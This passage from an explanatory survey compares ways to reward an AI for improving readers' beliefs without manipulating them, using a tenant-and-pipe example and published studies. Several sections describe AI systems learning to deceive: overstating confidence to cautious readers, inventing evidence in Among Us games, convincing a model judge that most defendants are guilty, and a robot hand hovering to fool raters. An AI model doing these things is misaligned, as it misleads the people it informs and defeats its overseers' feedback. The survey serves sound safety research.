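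- A program takes a trivia question with a known answer and turns it into an open request for a paragraph on the topic.
- The model writes the paragraph.
- A reader sees the paragraph and the original question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
- The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

An accuracy reward would also subtract the score of the reader's prior. Leaving out the subtraction doesn't affect what the model learns, because nothing it writes can change the prior.

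Reinforcement can only strengthen what a model already does, so Band and colleagues first taught their model to express doubt. They sampled many of its answers to each request, had another model summarise them in one paragraph, and trained the first model on the summaries. If nine in ten samples gave the same answer, the summary would state it with about 90 per cent confidence.

Human readers would have been too slow for the reinforcement learning stage, so two small models replaced them. One listed the answers that a paragraph supports, and the other gave each answer a probability. A KL penalty discouraged the writer from drifting into text that would score well only with these two models.

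Band and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in this way and compared it with a version trained to be factually correct. Both human and simulated readers of the calibrated model made much better calibrated forecasts, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, these results also held for science questions, biomedical questions and biographies, which the model had not been trained on. The model's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 got far more facts right. In the biographies, some of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

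However, the instructions told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. A reader who follows them has no prior belief to hold on to and little reason to want a particular answer, and mostly copies the stated confidence into the forecast. The experiments show that a model can learn to report its own uncertainty, but not how it would behave with readers who distort what they read.

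Later work models the reader slightly more realistically. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat a phrase such as "probably" as a spread of probabilities that different readers might take it to mean. Their method rewrites finished answers and improved calibration by up to 58 per cent on three question-answering tests. It accounts for differences in how readers interpret the words, but not in how they then change their beliefs.

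The choice of scoring rule matters too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model with five different proper scoring rules, all of which in theory give the best expected score to honest forecasts. The logarithmic score produced the best-calibrated forecaster, while the Brier score, which uses squared errors, produced the one that best separated events that happened from events that did not. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a forecast of 70 per cent can be right only over many cases, and that rewarding a model for one outcome at a time can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

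### Accurate beliefs from inaccurate statements

An accuracy reward depends on what the reader believes, so with a biased reader the best-paid statement may be untrue. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a leak at 80 per cent, and the tenant starts at 0.5 and follows the linear rule with w = 0.7. If the tenant takes the assistant's figure x as an honest estimate, the figure that leads to the right belief satisfies

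0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × x = 0.80, so x = 0.93

An assistant that says 80 per cent leaves the tenant at 71 per cent and gets 0.03 bits less reward on average than one that says 93 per cent. If the evidence supports any figure above 85 per cent, the assistant gets the most reward by claiming certainty, because even that moves this tenant only to 85 per cent.

An over-reacting tenant needs the opposite treatment. If the evidence puts the chance at 60 per cent and the tenant has b = 3, then

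(x / (1 − x))³ = 1.5, so x = 0.53

This tenant would end at 0.77 if told the truth. The understatement is worth 0.105 bits to the assistant, more than three times what the overstatement was worth with the cautious tenant.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) showed that this works on people. Participants used a slider to answer questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They then saw an AI's advice marked on the same slider and could change their answer. They left it unchanged about half the time.

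Vodrahalli and colleagues trained neural networks on thousands of these responses to predict whether a person would revise their answer and by how much. They then searched for the adjustment to the AI's stated confidence that would give people's final answers the best predicted log score, without changing which answer the AI favoured. The adjusted AI overstated its confidence.

In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, people who saw exaggerated advice generally improved more than people who saw honest advice. Among British participants, the exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on photographs of cities. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge their AI can mislead the user, and they say the method is not meant for practical use.

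The conditions favoured exaggeration. The advice was right 78 to 90 per cent of the time, while people on their own were right 64 to 73 per cent of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. They also got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not learn that the AI was overconfident. A tenant who learns that "93 per cent" means 80 will start to discount the assistant's figures, and the assistant must then exaggerate further to get the same effect, until its figures tell the tenant little.

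Exaggeration also harms readers who don't need it. A reader who takes the assistant's figure at face value, and is told 93 per cent when the truth is 80, loses 0.125 bits, four times what the cautious tenant gains. If the assistant can tell the two kinds of reader apart, it will give them different figures for the same pipe. If it can't, and half the readers are of each kind, its best single figure is 83 per cent.

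A designer could reduce the conflict by scoring the stated figure as well as the reader's belief. With equal weights, the assistant would again say 83 per cent, and the cautious tenant would end at 0.73. Putting more weight on the statement would make the assistant more honest but the tenant's belief less accurate. However, much of what an assistant writes contains no figure to score. In the Among Us experiments, for example, an accuracy reward led some speakers to invent evidence against the real impostor.

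### Requiring calibrated statements

A designer could require the sender's statements to be calibrated, instead of rewarding it for what readers believe, and let it pursue some other goal within that constraint. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out what a self-interested sender would do if the reader takes every stated probability at face value. The sender may choose any predictions, as long as the average gap between what it states and what is true stays within a set limit.

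With a budget of zero, the problem is the same as the prosecutor and judge example. The prosecutor's best investigation amounts to telling the judge "50 per cent" about 60 defendants in 100, which is perfectly calibrated. If the average gap may be as large as five percentage points, he can say "50 per cent" about 70 defendants, of whom 43 per cent are guilty. The conviction rate rises from 60 to 70 per cent, and the ten additional people convicted are all innocent.

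Feng and Tang prove that when the sender's payoff depends only on the prediction, the sender's best predictions are too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom and accurate in the middle. An assistant that helps cautious readers also overstates high probabilities and understates low ones, but it pushes moderate predictions toward the extremes as well. An auditor who found overconfidence at the extremes would need to check the moderate predictions to distinguish the two cases.

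Calibration alone is a weak safeguard against a sender with an interest in the outcome. A sender can be calibrated but uninformative, for instance by always quoting the base rate. Band and colleagues' log score avoids this problem because it rises when the reader becomes both confident and right.

### Scoring an ideal listener

A designer can also stop measuring the tenant's belief and compute the reward from the belief that a Bayesian would reach after the same message. The assistant then gains nothing by exploiting the tenant's biases. It gets 0.029 bits for the detector reading however the tenant responds, and nothing for repeating the reading or for a leaflet that merely anchors the tenant. If the Bayesian knows the signalling scheme, a direction reward averages zero.

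But the assistant's reward then does not depend on what the tenant comes to believe. The tenant with b = 3 is still worse informed after the reading than before it. Two wordings that carry the same evidence get the same reward, even if one misleads most people. If something else in training, such as users' approval, favours the misleading wording, this reward does not counteract it.

The method also needs an agreed prior. The meter reading is worth 0.32 bits to a Bayesian whose prior is 0.2, but only 0.07 bits to one whose prior is 0.02. On a contested question, choosing the prior would settle much of the argument in advance.

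The ideal listener must also know the likelihoods, including how the assistant chose what to mention. Nobody has these numbers for free text, so in practice a designer would ask a language model to act as the Bayesian listener. Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, and an AI prosecutor learned in training to convince it that nearly every defendant was guilty.

### What people would believe after looking into it

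In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes a standard based on the listener's own judgment instead of a theorist's. A person is in semi-ideal conditions on a question if they have seen all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move them away from the belief they would endorse in those conditions. KL divergence can measure how far their actual belief is from that one.

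The test covers true statements that mislead, such as unrepresentative facts, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on a prior or decide whether an AI has intentions. Tarsney rejects the simpler standard of what the evidence supports, because a system that aimed at justified beliefs might deceive people for their own good. It could hide a vaccine's side effects to keep people from exaggerating the danger. An accuracy reward has the same fault when it favours telling the cautious tenant 93 per cent.

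Tarsney's own test doesn't clearly rule out that exaggeration. If time and information would remove the tenant's caution, the tenant would endorse 0.80, which is exactly where the false figure leads. If the caution would remain, the tenant would endorse 0.71, which is where the honest figure leads. Even then, the false figure brings the tenant closer to 0.71 than silence would, so it wouldn't count as deceptive under the test. A designer who wants honest statements therefore has to require them separately.

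Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions deliberately don't require people to reason well, since otherwise somebody would have to decide what good reasoning is. A standard based on these conditions, if used to repair bias, would therefore still contain whatever biases survive reflection. Confirmation bias may be one, because a person with more material and more time also has more to misread.

Applying the test means comparing what people believe at first, what they believe after reading the AI's output, and what they believe after an honest attempt to create semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers can produce new versions cheaply. He therefore suggests running the test once per generation and using the results to train a separate defensive system that adds context to other systems' statements. That system would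 also learn from belief changes, but its target would be the beliefs of people who had looked into the matter.

### Modelling the listener

A designer who knows what mistakes a listener makes can adjust the reward to account for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the theory for ordinary human feedback. In one of its examples, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, so that on video it seemed to be holding the ball. People rated this highly, and the hand learned to hover. A designer who knew that the raters believed they had seen a grasp could credit the high ratings to grasping instead of hovering.

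In the theory, a rating is the sum of the features that the person believes were present, each weighted by how much the person values it. A designer who knows the beliefs can solve for the values if the beliefs vary enough. If every video makes hovering look like grasping, the designer cannot learn from the ratings how much people value hovering, and needs a video from another angle.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a looser model of those beliefs is enough if it can express everything the true one can and still determines the person's values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a language model, but they ran no experiments.

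For a belief-change reward, the same idea means working backwards from the tenant's report. A tenant with a prior of 0.5 and w = 0.7 who reports 0.71 must have received evidence that supports 0.80, so the designer computes the reward from 0.80. This is safe only if w is right. If w is really 0.9, the tenant reports 0.77, and the designer, still assuming 0.7, infers that the evidence supports 0.89. The size reward is then 0.49 bits when it should be 0.28. Without the correction it would have been 0.22, which is much closer.

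Working backwards also doesn't expose false evidence, because a tenant who believes an invented reading gives the same report as a tenant who heard a real one.

A more cautious method gives less weight to suspect feedback without trying to correct it. In the usual model of human preferences,

probability of preferring answer A to answer B = logistic(β × (value of A − value of B))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably people choose the better answer. Designers normally use the same β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge how likely it is that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lowers β when bias seems likely. The model considers the chosen answer as well as the question, so a sound choice on a question that invites error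 keeps its full weight.

A test of the method used questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the unbiased answer 42 per cent of the time before training. Ordinary training on these labels reduced that to under 2 per cent, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 68 per cent.

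Success depended almost entirely on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four kinds where it did little better than chance, the share was almost the same as with ordinary training. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and had reversed its scores in those cases.

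Every question had a correct answer, and every wrong label came from a known bias, but neither is guaranteed with real belief reports. A judge that reads "the tenant moved from 0.70 to 0.62" can't tell whether the cause was caution, wishful thinking or reasonable distrust of the assistant. Horter and colleagues also recognise that letting a language model overrule what people have explicitly said could be paternalistic. The risk is greater for political beliefs, where what the judge treats as a bias may reflect its own political leanings.

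All of these methods need a model of human error, and a sender could use the same model to exploit people. Vodrahalli and colleagues used networks that predict how a person will respond to any stated confidence. Their goal was to make people more accurate, but a shop could use the same networks to sell more by changing one line of the objective. Yu and colleagues' system did something very similar when it designed signals for a self-interested sender.

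Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because a sender trained against it learns from the rewards what the model misses, just as the AI in Williams and colleagues' study learned what their filter missed.

### Taking beliefs out of the reward

Another approach removes the AI's incentive to manipulate a belief without specifying what the belief should be. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show how an AI's action affects the world and, through it, the reward. The AI has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to the reward.

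Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to what they call delicate states, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs may be one. The designer computes the reward as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have under a harmless default action, so the AI gets no reward for its actual effect on that state.

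In a toy example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The repaired agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the repaired agent takes the short way.

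The second test was a simulated recommender system whose users grow fonder of whatever they see. Treating preferences as delicate slowed but did not stop their drift, and it did not meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a delicate state to be stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs may qualify because they already withstand pressure from many sources. But biases make beliefs respond to things that carry no information, so an assistant can still anchor the tenant by mentioning a figure for no particular reason.

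This repair reduces usefulness much more for a belief-change reward than for the recommender. The recommender's reward came from clicks, which its recommendations could affect without changing users' preferences. A message can affect a belief-change reward only through the tenant's belief. If the designer replaces the tenant's posterior with the belief the tenant would have had anyway, every message earns the same reward and the assistant learns nothing.

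A designer could exclude some beliefs from the reward and keep others. For example, the reward might depend on the tenant's belief about the pipe, but be calculated as if the tenant's trust in the assistant had stayed at its starting level. The assistant would then gain nothing by building up trust in early messages to exploit in later ones. It could still exploit an anchor on the question about the pipe.

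The two may also be impossible to separate in practice, because people judge a claim partly by how much they trust its source. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects. The designer has to simulate what the tenant would have believed after a different message, which still requires a model of how people change their minds.

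### Auditing what people come to believe

A developer can test how a system affects people's beliefs, however the system was trained. The basic design is a randomised trial in which some people talk to the system and others don't, and everyone rates their beliefs beforehand, afterwards and again some weeks later. Language models can't replace the participants, because some of the models that Shen and colleagues tested consistently overestimated the size of belief changes and others underestimated it.

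An audit also needs some questions with known answers. Many of the statements Shen and colleagues used were matters of judgement, such as whether overworking can improve a person's life. Ratings of these statements show how much people changed their minds, but not whether they were right to. When the answer is known, the auditor can compute the accuracy reward and check whether the system's users end up better informed than the control group.

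The test for excess movement works on questions whose answers nobody knows, if the auditor collects at least three reports on each question from many users. In a related test, the auditor regresses each change in belief on the belief before it. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as happens when people over-react.

Careless reporting distorts both tests in the same direction. If reports vary around the real belief with variance σ², a Bayesian's slope becomes

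−σ² / (variance of real beliefs + σ²)

For example, if real beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and reporting errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope is about −0.14, so a perfectly rational group would seem to over-react.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the report before last, which doesn't share an error with the latest change. To correct the movement test, they multiply each change by the one before it. Noise alone makes this product negative on average, because an error that raises one change lowers the next. They use the product's size to estimate how much movement the noise has added.

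The correction assumes that errors average zero and are independent from one report to the next. The errors of people who remember their last answer, or who round to the nearest ten, don't fit these assumptions. More seriously, real over-reaction can look like noise. For example, the assistant that alternates readings sends the tenant with b = 3 from 0.50 to 0.77 and back, and the true excess movement is 0.074 per step. Because each change reverses the one before, the correction counts 0.147 per step as noise and subtracts it. This leaves −0.074, which would class the tenant as too slow to change.

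An auditor of human users should therefore measure the noise separately, for example by asking a control group the same question twice with nothing relevant in between. People will remember their first answer, which will make their second too similar to it, so this gives a lower limit on the noise.

Audits work best if developers don't train on the results. A sender penalised for excess movement in training could still earn a high reward by convincing undecided people of something false in one step and then dropping the subject, because a single jump from a probability of 0.50 never counts as excess movement.

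The table shows how far each repair deals with three ways in which a sender can profit from a listener's mistakes.

| Repair | Exploiting a bias in updating | Selecting true facts | False or exaggerated statements | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the reader's accuracy | Removes the gain from making beliefs less accurate | Removes the gain from misleading selections | Can encourage them | The truth |
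| Require calibrated statements | No effect | No effect | Limits them | Many stated probabilities with known outcomes |
| Score an ideal listener | Removes the gain, but not the user's error | Works only if the listener knows how the sender chose | Works only if the listener can check | An agreed prior and likelihoods |
| Compare with semi-ideal beliefs | Works for biases that reflection cures | Removes the gain | Allows those that bring beliefs closer | Thousands of hours of human work |
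| Model the bias and correct for it | Works if the model is right | No effect | No effect | A model of human error that senders can't exploit |
| Take delicate beliefs out of the reward | Works only for those beliefs | Works only for those beliefs | Works only for those beliefs | Stable beliefs and a natural baseline |
| Audit users' beliefs | Detects excess movement | Detects it on questions with known answers | Detects them on questions with known answers | Repeated reports and a separate measure of noise |
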